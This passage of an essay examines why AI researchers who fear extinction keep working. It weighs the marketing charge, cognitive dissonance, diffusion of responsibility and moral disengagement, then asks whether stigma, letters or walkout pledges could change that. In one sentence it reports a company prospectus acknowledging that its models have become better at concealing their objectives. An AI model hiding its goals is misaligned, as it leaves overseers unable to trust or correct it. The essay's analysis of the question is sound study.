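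These explanations need different evidence. Proof that a researcher is frightened counts against marketing, but it doesn't show that they stay because, for example, they fear a careless rival. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, writes that outsiders are suspicious because most of the people who publish warnings then go back to work and announce, almost bragging, that progress is accelerating. He imagines a future species reading their essays and concluding that they were "poisoned by the conviction that they had no choice". This charge of self-justification assumes that their fear is real.

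### The charge that the fear is marketing

In June 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport accused AI companies of "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, but that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they must stop and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders. His argument leaves out people such as Joe Carlsmith, who believe the warnings but think, rightly or wrongly, that one company stopping alone would make things worse.

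Others made similar charges after Coxon resigned. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Lennard asks in The Intercept's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) whether the warnings are hype to attract money, and finds it suspicious that they came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But she considers it a waste of time to speculate about what executives believe, and her main complaint is that talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of AI.

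The media scholar Michael Serazio thinks the warnings can be sincere and still sell AI, "intentional or not". In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he says that a technology that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. This is the most plausible version of the charge, but it concerns the warnings' effect rather than why people give them, so it is no reason to think Hubinger or Marks is lying.

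### Evidence against it

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, part of their book's online supplement, that they and others warned of the danger years before the AI companies existed, when they had no product to sell. They told Altman and Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI that starting it seemed foolish. They also point out that AI companies often play the danger down. When Altman avoided the subject of extinction before the Senate in May 2023, he passed up an ideal chance to advertise it. He may have wanted to reassure lawmakers while impressing investors, though, and two weeks later he signed the public statement on extinction risk.

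Serazio's own research gives another reason for doubt. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials show people organising book clubs and writing fan letters. If the companies thought fear of extinction attracted customers, some of it would probably appear in their advertising. Seymour's argument, however, is mainly about investors rather than customers.

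*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company devoted about 94 pages of its roughly 300-page prospectus to risks. Anthropic acknowledged that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization", that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so the company had reason not to feign concern. But they can also sue over omitted risks, so lawyers have reason to include even dangers that executives consider remote. The document is fairly good evidence that some staff are worried, but weak evidence of how worried the executives are.

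Share prices are limited evidence of how warnings about AI affect the value of the companies that issue them. On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman backed him, technology shares in the S&P 500 fell 1.67%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). But Altman had also confirmed that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until 2027, and oil prices and interest rates were unsettling investors. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) found that chipmakers fell that morning while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose, perhaps because a slowdown would let them spend less on data centres. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares that day, so share prices could not show how the warnings affected investors' valuation of either company. Even if talk of superhuman power raised a company's value,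 a call to slow down could lower it.

The wider claim that extinction talk drives investment may have the order backwards. ChatGPT attracted money and attention to AI, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that the worry may have followed from that. At least one experiment also provides evidence against the claim that such talk distracts people from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Hoes and Gilardi exposed people to stories about existential risk. Participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. Such talk might still distract governments and funders, even if it doesn't distract individuals.

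Some critics, including a reader of Newport's blog, think the companies want regulation that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. Another reader replied that the cost of computing power already keeps small companies out. The motive is possible, but it fits executives much better than the staff who signed the July letter anonymously. One of those signers, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a comment saved by akrolsmir that many outsiders still think AI's capabilities "might be marketing", while people inside the companies are debating whether AI will take two years or four to advance itself beyond human control.

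By September, even Newport had moved towards another explanation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he guesses that leaders and many employees hold a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. He thinks the companies could abandon their most dangerous agents at almost no cost to projected revenue, and are therefore acting "outside market interest". He gives no figures, and customers do pay for agents that can work alone for hours. But if he is right, the fear is sincere, and we still need to explain why people who feel it continue the work.

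### Cognitive dissonance

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they do. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people try to reduce it by changing their behaviour, changing a belief, or adding beliefs that resolve the conflict. FORRT's open textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance* gives the example of a meat-eater who cares about animals and convinces himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm them.

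The classic test is Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). (James Carlsmith is not the philosopher who joined Anthropic.) Students at Stanford spent an hour on deliberately dull tasks. They spent half an hour filling a tray with spools and emptying it again, then turned pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter asked some of them to tell the next participant, who was really an assistant, that the experiment had been enjoyable, offering half of them $1 and the other half $20 (more than $200 today). A control group told no lie. Someone apparently unconnected with the experiment then asked all the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

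| Group (20 students each) | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 |

The students who received $1 rated the tasks highest. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was enough to explain the lie, so the students who received it could go on thinking the tasks were dull. They thought $1 wasn't enough, so the students who received that reduced their discomfort by deciding they had found the tasks fairly enjoyable.

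Later researchers usually asked people to write an essay against their own opinion, and varied how free they felt to refuse. People who feel free to refuse should change their minds more, because they can't tell themselves they had to write it. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Feeling free to refuse made no significant difference, but people who argued against their own opinion did move towards the position they had argued for, compared with people who wrote about something neutral.

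So arguing for a position can change what people think, but dissonance may not be the reason. They may have found some of their own arguments convincing. The replication weakens the theory's main experimental support, though it doesn't directly refute the 1959 result because it didn't repeat that experiment with its two payments. Sleegers (2024), in *When replication fails*, adds that many older dissonance studies were too small to be reliable.

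### What the theory predicts about people who build AI

The simplest prediction is that researchers who keep building frontier AI will come to think it less dangerous. Believing that AI could kill everyone conflicts badly with helping to build it, and lowering their estimate of the risk is easier than resigning.

Marks reports that senior staff are the most concerned, which doesn't fit the idea that researchers talk themselves out of their fear. Senior staff have usually been doing the work longest and should have had the most time to do that. His impression could be wrong or true only of Anthropic. Senior staff may also know more. Axios points out that companies see unreleased models weeks before the public does, and new evidence of danger could outweigh any wish to feel better. People who were already worried may also have been more likely to join Anthropic early and rise within it.

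Surveys offer only a weak test. Field asked AI experts whether others generally overstate catastrophic risks, on a scale where 5 meant strong agreement. The average was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. The gap between industry and academics is in the predicted direction, but the published averages are consistent with groups of only 14 people in industry and seven safety researchers, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. In the much larger 2023 survey, the median risk estimate was the same for researchers in industry and in universities. Neither survey followed people over time, so neither can show whether builders became less worried after they started the work or were less worried to begin with.

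The $20 group suggests a different prediction. Those students kept their low opinion of the tasks because the money already explained why they had lied. Frontier researchers earn far more than they could almost anywhere else, so on this reading they can keep a high estimate of extinction risk without much discomfort. This would also explain why the best-paid staff are the most worried. But few people would think any salary excuses risking everyone's life in the way that $20 excused a small lie.

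Researchers who can't lower their risk estimate or justify the work by the pay can still take Festinger's remaining option and add beliefs. They can keep the 10% estimate and add that someone else would do the work, that their company is more careful, or that China would otherwise win. This explanation fits the public statements much better than the simple prediction does. But the statements also fit people who stay because those reasons are good, since honest and self-deceived researchers would both report a high risk and a list of reasons for staying.

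The timing of stated reasons can help distinguish real reasons from rationalizations. Carlsmith published his reasons, and a long list of objections, as he moved to Anthropic. That makes them less likely to be excuses built up over years in the job, though people can also start justifying a decision as soon as they privately make it. The essay experiments add a reason for caution, since an employee who often explains the company's strategy to recruits or friends may come to believe it more firmly, whether or not they feel any dissonance.

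Swante Scholz of Google is hard to fit into any version of the theory. In his comment on the July letter, he worries that his company is "contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe much more likely. He doesn't play down the risk, excuse his employer or give any reason for staying. Supporting the letter may have eased some of his discomfort by letting him act on his concern without leaving.

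### Diffusion of responsibility

John Darley and Bibb Latané studied another way that worried people fail to act. In their 1968 experiment, each student sat alone in a room and talked to others over an intercom about college life. One voice, a recording, began to stammer, choke and ask for help, as if the speaker were having a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only one listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

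Darley and Latané concluded that the presence of others spreads responsibility and blame, so each person feels less pressure to act. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms were visibly upset. Their hands trembled, and they asked whether the victim was all right. In a 1970 book, Latané and Darley added that participants persistently denied being affected by the other listeners. So people can be sincerely upset, fail to act because others are present, and not know that this is why.

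Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, describes a "deadly race" in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Each company and each researcher is waiting for the others to stop. But a listener in the experiment could have saved the victim without anyone else's help, whereas Gao may be right that one company stopping wouldn't save anyone. The listeners also hadn't caused the seizure, while a capability researcher who keeps working adds to the danger.

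Individual reluctance matters much more when several people must act than when one is enough. If five listeners each had an independent 31% chance of going for help, at least one would go 84% of the time (1 − 0.69⁵), so the victim would be about as safe as with a single listener. But a slowdown needs many people to act at once. If three of the five had to act, enough of them would do so only about 18% of the time, compared with 97% if each had an 85% chance of acting.

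The listeners couldn't see or hear how the others were reacting, but frontier staff can find out. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. People who wanted to hide behind the group would have little reason to sign for that purpose.

### The problem of many hands

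The way organisations divide their work can also make it hard to tell who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is responsible for the outcome. Unlike diffusion of responsibility, which is about what people in a group feel, this problem is about who is actually to blame, and it would remain even if everyone involved felt guilty.

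In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Faulty software, missing hardware protections and poor handling of early complaints all contributed, so no single mistake explained the injuries. Far more people contribute to a frontier model, from those who collect the data to the executives who decide whether to release it. Each can truthfully say the model would not have been dangerous without the others.

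Scholz's comment shows how this affects what people say. He writes that "my company" is contributing to the race, rather than that he is. That may be accurate, because many Google engineers do work that has nothing to do with frontier models. But if someone in pretraining used the same wording, they would leave out their own work, the most important contribution they know about. Thompson argued that even when many people contribute to an outcome, each remains responsible for their part unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Researchers who publicly describe the danger can't claim ignorance, and they can hardly claim compulsion if they have other job offers.

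Some evidence suggests that AI developers think in this divided way. In a 2023 study, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often saw the questions in ethics guidelines as outside their power or responsibility, partly because they built components that other people would combine and use. The study covered everyday harms, not extinction, and it didn't focus on frontier companies, whose staff control much more of the finished product.

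### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura asked how people who have ordinary moral standards take part in serious harm without feeling that they have broken them. He called the answer moral disengagement and described eight ways of doing it. Five have close parallels in what frontier companies and their staff have written:

| Method | Possible example | Why it could still be true |
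|---|---|---|
| Moral justification: the harm serves a good end | Anthropic calls building AI "a calculated bet" | A careful developer may lower the risk |
| Advantageous comparison: others are worse | Marks says companies believe their rivals are less responsible | Some companies do have weaker safeguards |
| Euphemism: a milder name for the act | Grace Atwood of Anthropic writes that slowing down "does not mean decrease pace of research" | Moving effort into safety could help at the same speed |
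| Displacement: someone or something else is in charge | Jon Wolverton of Google says competition "constrained" companies' work on catastrophic risks | Competition does limit what a company can afford |
| Diffusion: everyone shares the blame | Gao says no one will stop alone | A lone halt may achieve little |

The other three methods are playing down the consequences, dehumanising the victims and blaming them. They fit the worried staff badly. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, calls building something smarter than people without knowing how to control it "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Someone trying to keep the consequences out of mind would be unlikely to describe it that way. But she says the industry is doing it, so her comment is compatible with displacing the responsibility.

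The right-hand column shows the main problem with applying Bandura's theory to arguments, which is that matching a statement to a method doesn't show that the speaker is deceiving themselves. A surgeon who says that an operation will hurt but save the patient's life is also offering a moral justification.

Comparing people who do different jobs in the same institution works better. In a 2005 study of staff at prisons that carried out the death penalty, Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo found that the teams that performed executions relied most on moral disengagement, while the teams that comforted the families rejected it. A similar study could compare pretraining researchers, safety researchers and office staff at one AI company. If the people who built the models most directly were also the most likely to agree that "someone else would do it anyway", self-justification would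 look more likely. The investigators would have to question people before and after they changed jobs, because those who already believed it might choose capability work. No published study seems to have done this at a frontier company.

### What would separate the explanations

| Observation | If the reasons are sincere and decisive | If they are self-justification | If the fear is marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
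| Private messages come to light | As much fear as in public, and decisions that depend on the reasons | As much fear, with the reasons appearing after the decisions | Much less fear than in public |
| Warnings begin to cost the company customers | Warnings continue | Warnings continue | Warnings fade |
| China accepts a slowdown that inspectors can verify | People who cited China support stopping | They find a new reason to go on | The company praises the deal and lobbies to weaken it |
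| A researcher moves from safety to capability work | Their views change only with new evidence | They soon find the case for capability work stronger | No particular change |
| Outsiders with nothing at stake hear the reasons | Many find them persuasive | Few do | No particular result |

Only the first row has much evidence so far. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that this was "not a marketing stunt". He also reported greater fear in private than in public, the opposite of what we would expect if the fear were marketing. This is one former employee's account, but Hubinger and Marks supported its main claim when staying quiet would have been easier. Marketing is therefore a poor explanation for the fear that researchers like them express, though it could still explain when and how some executives choose to speak.

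It is hard to tell sincere reasons from self-justification, and the answer surely differs from person to person. Many people probably believe their reasons but would be slow to notice if those reasons stopped being true. Researchers can test this on themselves by asking what they would do if their most important reason turned out to be false.

### Convenient reasons can be good ones

A researcher's belief that a careful company lowers the risk may be true even if she holds it because it is comfortable. A scientist whose drug would make her rich has a motive to think that it works, but doctors find out by running a trial. Regardless of why anyone finds them attractive, the replaceability argument depends on who else would take the job, and the argument about China depends on how large the American lead is.

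Motives matter more when outsiders have to take someone's word. Anyone can check the reasoning in Carlsmith's essay, or compare Amodei's estimate of America's lead with other people's. But the public can't easily check an executive's promise to halt a dangerous training run, or a researcher's report that colleagues would listen to their objections. The executive's motives matter a great deal here, because keeping the promise would mean losing a fortune.

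## Whether building superintelligence could become professionally shameful

People sometimes keep unenforceable promises because breaking them would disgrace them among their colleagues. If building superintelligence were similarly disgraceful, researchers who did it would risk losing collaborators, friends and future jobs, even if the work were legal. Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who replied to Eth's list of reasons, argued in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) that if AI research became as stigmatised as white nationalism, researchers sensitive to social pressure would largely abandon it. He thought a backlash strong enough to slow AGI was fairly likely by 2043. Frontier AI jobs are still among the most sought after in the world.

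### What a professional stigma needs

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. More than a hundred Chinese scientists quickly condemned him in public, his university dismissed him, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. His case had four features that a professional stigma seems to need:

- Colleagues could recognise the act. Either a scientist had started a pregnancy with an edited embryo or he hadn't.
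- They broadly agreed that it was wrong, at least while the technique was so unsafe.
- They were willing to make him pay for it in standing and work.
- He had no easy excuse. He said he wanted to protect the girls from HIV, but doctors had safer ways of doing that.

The second and third features make up what political scientists call a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for those with a given identity, and say we recognise a breach because it "generates disapproval or stigma". In their account, norms spread among states in three stages. First, campaigners persuade a few states to adopt the norm. Then other states follow in a "cascade", partly to conform and partly to be well thought of. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

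The cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have joined. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage in the more than eighty years from 1848 to 1930, and some 48 more adopted it in the next two decades. Many norms never get that far. It also matters which states join, because a norm can't achieve its purpose without certain "critical" states. A ban on land mines gained much more from the support of France and Britain, which made mines, than it would have from that of a country that had never owned any.

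AI researchers aren't states, so the one-third figure isn't a target for them. But a profession also has critical members. If the people who lead pretraining at three or four companies thought the work was shameful, that would matter more than if a thousand academics did.

Finnemore and Sikkink also point out that norms lead people to justify their actions. They took the United States' explanations of why it still needed land mines in Korea as evidence that it recognised an emerging norm against them. By that test, a weak norm against building superintelligence may already exist. Carlsmith, Marks and Amodei have all published long explanations of why they do their work, which engineers who write accounting software don't do. They could be answering critics whose standard they reject, but Carlsmith at least clearly accepts that the work needs defending.

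### What each reason does to those conditions

A good enough excuse can protect someone from disapproval even when everyone agrees that the act is wrong. Sykes and Matza reached this conclusion about juvenile delinquents in *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957). Many of the delinquents felt guilty and admired honest people. Sykes and Matza argued that these boys had stretched the exceptions the law allows, such as self-defence and necessity, rather than rejected society's rules, and that doing so before the offence made it easier to commit.

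Sykes and Matza listed five such techniques: denying responsibility, denying that anyone was hurt, denying that the victim counts, attacking the accusers, and appealing to a higher loyalty. They admitted that the evidence was fragmentary. Researchers have since applied the idea to adults in respectable jobs, and *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* mentions work on fraud and embezzlement.

An excuse, true or not, can protect a researcher from stigma if colleagues accept it, and colleagues who rely on the same excuse can't easily reject it.

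Researchers who argue that they are replaceable accept that the outcome would be terrible and deny only their responsibility for it. Nearly everyone at a frontier company can make the same argument, so it protects the whole staff from blame.

The argument that democracies must build superintelligence before China does appeals to a higher loyalty, and it can shift the shame from building superintelligence to refusing to build it. If democracies must build it first, a researcher who refuses has let them down and may face more disapproval for leaving than for staying.

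Capability work looks honourable when people do it in the hope of improving a company from inside. Suppose two people do identical pretraining work, one for the money and the other to gain enough standing to argue for caution. Their colleagues can't see the difference, so anyone who condemns the job also condemns the one they admire for seeking caution. One capability researcher at Anthropic thought there was about a 25% chance that his own work was a horrible mistake, yet he thought the same kind of work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world. Some disapproval of capability work therefore already exists, but it is directed at competitors.

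Stigma depends on agreement that the work is wrong, and researchers who think the benefits justify the risk see nothing to excuse. In the 2023 survey, only about a third of AI researchers wanted global progress to go more slowly, so disapproval of fast progress would not have had majority support even in the wider field.

People who say "not yet" are denying that the work does harm now. This postpones any shame, but it may also define what people will later be ashamed of. If a company publishes a threshold for dangerous automation of AI research and says what it must show before going further, its own staff could recognise when it had crossed that threshold without the promised evidence. They could then no longer use "not yet" as an excuse, unless the company had rewritten the threshold first.

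Pay and curiosity can make up for lost esteem, even if they don't excuse the work. In a later post, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, Miller (2025) accused four AI executives of "buying people's souls". If he is right that money is the motive, disapproval would have to be severe to outweigh several million dollars in shares.

Critics can make better use of race logic, the reasoning that one must go fast because a less careful rival will otherwise get there first. Anyone who races only for that reason has conceded that they should stop if the others stop. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote in a comment on the July letter, saved by akrolsmir, that "We can't do this unless everyone does." If every major developer accepted a limit that inspectors could verify, the arguments about replaceability and China would lose most of their force, and a researcher who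 secretly broke the limit would have few excuses left. Shame therefore seems more likely to help keep such an agreement in place than to bring one about.

### Why nearly identical groups can behave differently

Even people who already disapprove may wait for others to act. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how much can depend on the order in which they move. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. (This has nothing to do with the capability thresholds that companies set for their models.)

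Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, which is the number of people who must already be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, so the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody else would join, and the riot would end with one rioter.

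In general:

*r*(next) = *F*(*r*(now))

Here *r* is the share of people who have joined, and *F*(*r*) is the share whose thresholds are *r* or lower. The process stops when the two are equal, which happens in the first crowd only when everyone has joined and in the second when 1% have.

A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what their group does. Few people resigned after Coxon, but that doesn't show that few wanted to. Granovetter also applied the model to strikes, and expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with tenure. At an AI company, someone on a work visa would probably wait for more colleagues to resign first than someone with a fortune in vested shares would.

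The example makes groups look more fragile than they probably are. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added some randomness, so that people might join a little before their threshold or hold back a little after it. At one of the noise levels they used, each of the two people with a threshold of 2 would have about a 45% chance of joining a lone rioter, and someone with a threshold of 10 would have about a 14% chance, so one missing person hardly matters. In their simulations, the unpredictability of the group's behavior largely disappeared, and the effects of chance were stronger in larger groups.

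Frontier companies employ tens of thousands of people, so in this version of the model their employees' inaction is better evidence that most have high thresholds. But Macy and Evtushenko also let people drop out after joining, as a rioter can by going home. A researcher can't easily undo a resignation, so people are probably less impulsive about leaving a job, which would bring resignations closer to Granovetter's original model.

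### What a public letter changes

People respond to how many others they think have acted or would act, and they may guess wrong. If a thousand worried researchers keep quiet, each can believe they are nearly alone. The remedy is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Schulman hoped the July letter would help create it, and Klingner's hope for coordination between companies and countries also depends on it.

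Staff at OpenAI could see from the letter that hundreds of people at Anthropic and Google had signed it, along with several of the industry's chief scientists. Nearly a quarter of the signatures on the saved list were anonymous. They added to the total, but readers couldn't use them to find a colleague to approach.

Signing a letter is much easier than refusing to work, though, so a person can have a threshold of 10 for signing and 10,000 for refusing. The signatories also asked only for pacing tools, so their signatures are almost no evidence of how many thought building the next model was wrong.

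### A promise to walk out together

A proposal from May 2026 tried to address the harder decision. Researchers at seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, would promise to stop capability work for some months if enough of their peers made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish a running total for each company without naming the companies or the people. A survey would first establish what conditions researchers would accept.

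With such a pledge, nobody has to go first. In Granovetter's stalled crowd, suppose the pledge takes effect when three people have signed. The three people with thresholds of 0, 2 and 2 can all sign safely, because each knows that two others will act at the same moment. Once they have acted, the person with a threshold of 3 joins, and the rest follow. A pledge that takes effect at *k* signatures can succeed only if at least *k* people have thresholds of *k* − 1 or lower. If only 40% of researchers would ever stop, and each of them would do so only if at least 60% did, no value of *k* would work.

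The proposal faces considerable practical problems. It left open how many signatures it would take and how long the stoppage would last. Organisers would have to confirm that each person worked at a frontier company without creating a list that an employer could obtain. People on visas could lose the right to stay in America, and Chinese researchers could face worse than losing their jobs. One reader estimated that less trustworthy developers were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stoppage would need their staff as well. A walkout will also slow research less as AI does more of it.

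A walkout could stigmatize work on superintelligence long after the walkout ended. People who keep working during a strike do so visibly and are called scabs, and strikers have often shunned them long afterwards. If half of a pretraining team stopped work for three months, the other half would have to decide publicly whether to continue, which no open letter has required of them.

### Two cases of restraint and a weapons laboratory

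Biologists have twice held back from research they thought might be catastrophic. The first case began in 1971, when Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The cancer researcher Robert Pollack rang him to object, and Berg shelved the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten other leading scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms.

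As far as anyone knows, researchers complied with the pause. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of it with safety rules matched to the danger of each experiment. America's National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, issued formal guidelines the next year. In 1977, a team in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. The team had to repeat the work with approved material, and its leaders had to explain themselves to a Senate committee. The rules allowed colleagues to recognise a breach that they would have missed three years earlier.

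The second case concerns mirror life, bacteria built from molecules that are mirror images of those in all known organisms. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, so an escaped strain could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. The signatories included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had given up her own work towards a mirror cell. Their proposal would still allow scientists to make mirror-image molecules, which might be useful as drugs and can't reproduce.

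In both cases, people who wanted to do the research helped to draw the line. At the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, the objections came mainly from outside. Police arrested more than a thousand protesters at a blockade there in June 1982. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson spent time among the laboratory's scientists later that decade and described them in his 1996 book *Nuclear Rites*. Most thought their work was ethical, though he had expected to find troubled consciences. They included liberals and churchgoers, and they believed that nuclear weapons prevented war by making it too terrible to start.

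Gusterson argued that the laboratory helped produce this confidence. Secrecy kept scientists from discussing their work at home, so they depended more on one another, and taking part in a nuclear test marked a newcomer as a full member. The scientists thought they were preventing a massacre, so protesters who accused them of preparing one seemed to misunderstand the work and gave them little reason to feel ashamed.

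| | Recognisable act | Agreement that it is wrong | Colleagues who impose a cost | Excuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment | Broad, for a short pause | Peers, and later funders | Few |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Creating a mirror bacterium | Broad among those who spoke publicly | Funders could, but nobody has yet tested them | Few |
| Livermore, 1980s | Designing nuclear weapons | Strong among protesters, weak inside | Almost none inside | Deterrence and the Soviet Union |
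| Frontier AI, 2026 | Unclear, because each model is a step | Divided | Very few | All those above |

Frontier AI is closer to Livermore in most respects. A few organisations do the work, employees share a mission, and a foreign rival gives them a reason to continue. Biologists also had much less to lose. The 1974 pause lasted about seven months and came before the biotechnology industry had really begun, and "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that such an organism was at least a decade away. Berg later warned that scientists should agree on limits early, because it would be too late once company researchers dominated a field, as they already do in frontier AI.

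Shame is more likely among AI researchers than it was among Livermore's weapons designers, because Hubinger and many of his colleagues already agree with their critics that what their industry is building could kill everyone. The weapons designers thought their work made catastrophe less likely, and few would have agreed with the protesters about its purpose. AI researchers also talk to their critics. Miller complains that people worried about AI treat company staff as part of their own tribe, because the two groups are often friends, housemates or old classmates. He sees this as a failure of nerve, but a friend's disapproval is harder to dismiss than a protester's.

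### Signs of stigma so far

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, was the clearest attack on a company's moral standing. It says that Anthropic uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The mention of employees matters because Anthropic's reputation is one of the things it offers recruits. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories to the statement within a week.

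This is weak evidence of stigma against building superintelligence. The signatories condemn one company, mainly for hypocrisy, and its less outspoken rivals could make the same models without facing the same charge. The Center for AI Safety, which led the effort, said in its press release that its target was the gap between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. A broad coalition could also agree more easily to condemn one company than to condemn a type of work. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the signatories included Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Verdon, who can object to Anthropic's claims about safety without thinking that anyone should be ashamed of building powerful AI.

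Its best-known members are also mostly professors, founders and campaigners, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American society for AI research. Few of them decide who gets a job or a promotion at a frontier company. Several people who run frontier research signed the July letter, but they condemned nobody. A norm would need people like the July signatories to judge the act of building superintelligence as firmly as a company was judged in November.

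Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The statement clearly didn't deter investors, but they aren't a researcher's peers, so the fundraising is little evidence about professional shame.

Public opinion has moved further against superintelligence than opinion within the profession. Common Dreams reported that a Data for Progress poll, released the day after Coxon resigned, found that 68% of likely American voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI until rules were in place and to ban superintelligence. Some 25% opposed it, and even among Republicans 63% supported it. But the pollsters asked about a law, and someone can want the government to ban a product and still be proud of a daughter who works for the company that makes it.

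Protesters have tried to make the matter more personal. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Finnemore and Sikkink note that suffragettes also used hunger strikes, and that campaigners may have to act inappropriately to challenge accepted ideas of what is appropriate. Such a protest can make staff uncomfortable, but it does little to harm their careers.

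Hiring is better evidence, and most of it points the other way. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who left Google DeepMind after seven years, said he had turned down offers from other AI companies because of "severe concerns about the concentration of power". He did refuse the work, but his stated concern was power, not extinction. Meanwhile, candidates pay for coaching to pass these companies' interviews. Semafor reported Christiano's warning about AI alongside his new role at OpenAI's nonprofit. A few critics objected, but he kept his standing in the field. His role is in oversight rather than capability work, but his case shows that a researcher can still be associated with a frontier company and keep a reputation for caution.

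Stronger signs that the work was becoming shameful would come from inside the profession. Professors might decline to recommend students for pretraining jobs, conferences might refuse the companies' sponsorship, or former staff might leave the work off their CVs. Researchers could also ask new graduates how much extra pay they would need to join a frontier company instead of an equally interesting employer. If that premium rose each year, the work would be losing prestige, even if many people still applied.

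### How stigma could backfire

In his 2025 post, Miller calls for denouncing the people who work on AGI as "traitors to our species". He wants them to face intense shame and social exclusion, and then to regain acceptance by telling the public what they have seen. He includes safety staff in this, because he regards their work as largely public relations. He argues that a decade of polite persuasion has failed, and that people won't believe AI threatens their children if those warning them stay friendly with the people building it.

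An alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that he was one of Miller's intended targets and that the approach would not work on him. He said that he did the job because he took the danger seriously, and that he was willing to talk to people who disagreed. But someone in the discussion had brought up Adolf Eichmann, a chief organiser of the Holocaust, in which much of the researcher's extended family had died. He found the comparison abhorrent and did not want to talk to people who made it. The conversation had moved from his work to his critics' behaviour. Sykes and Matza would call this condemning the condemners, and here the critics had given him good grounds for it.

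Another reader suggested telling researchers "the work you're doing is evil" rather than "you are evil", because the second leaves no room for someone to change their mind gradually. Miller answered that the wrong was an individual one, because companies had paid people to ignore their own qualms. The reader's approach still seems more likely to change behaviour, since a researcher can stop doing a particular kind of work but can't do much about being a bad person.

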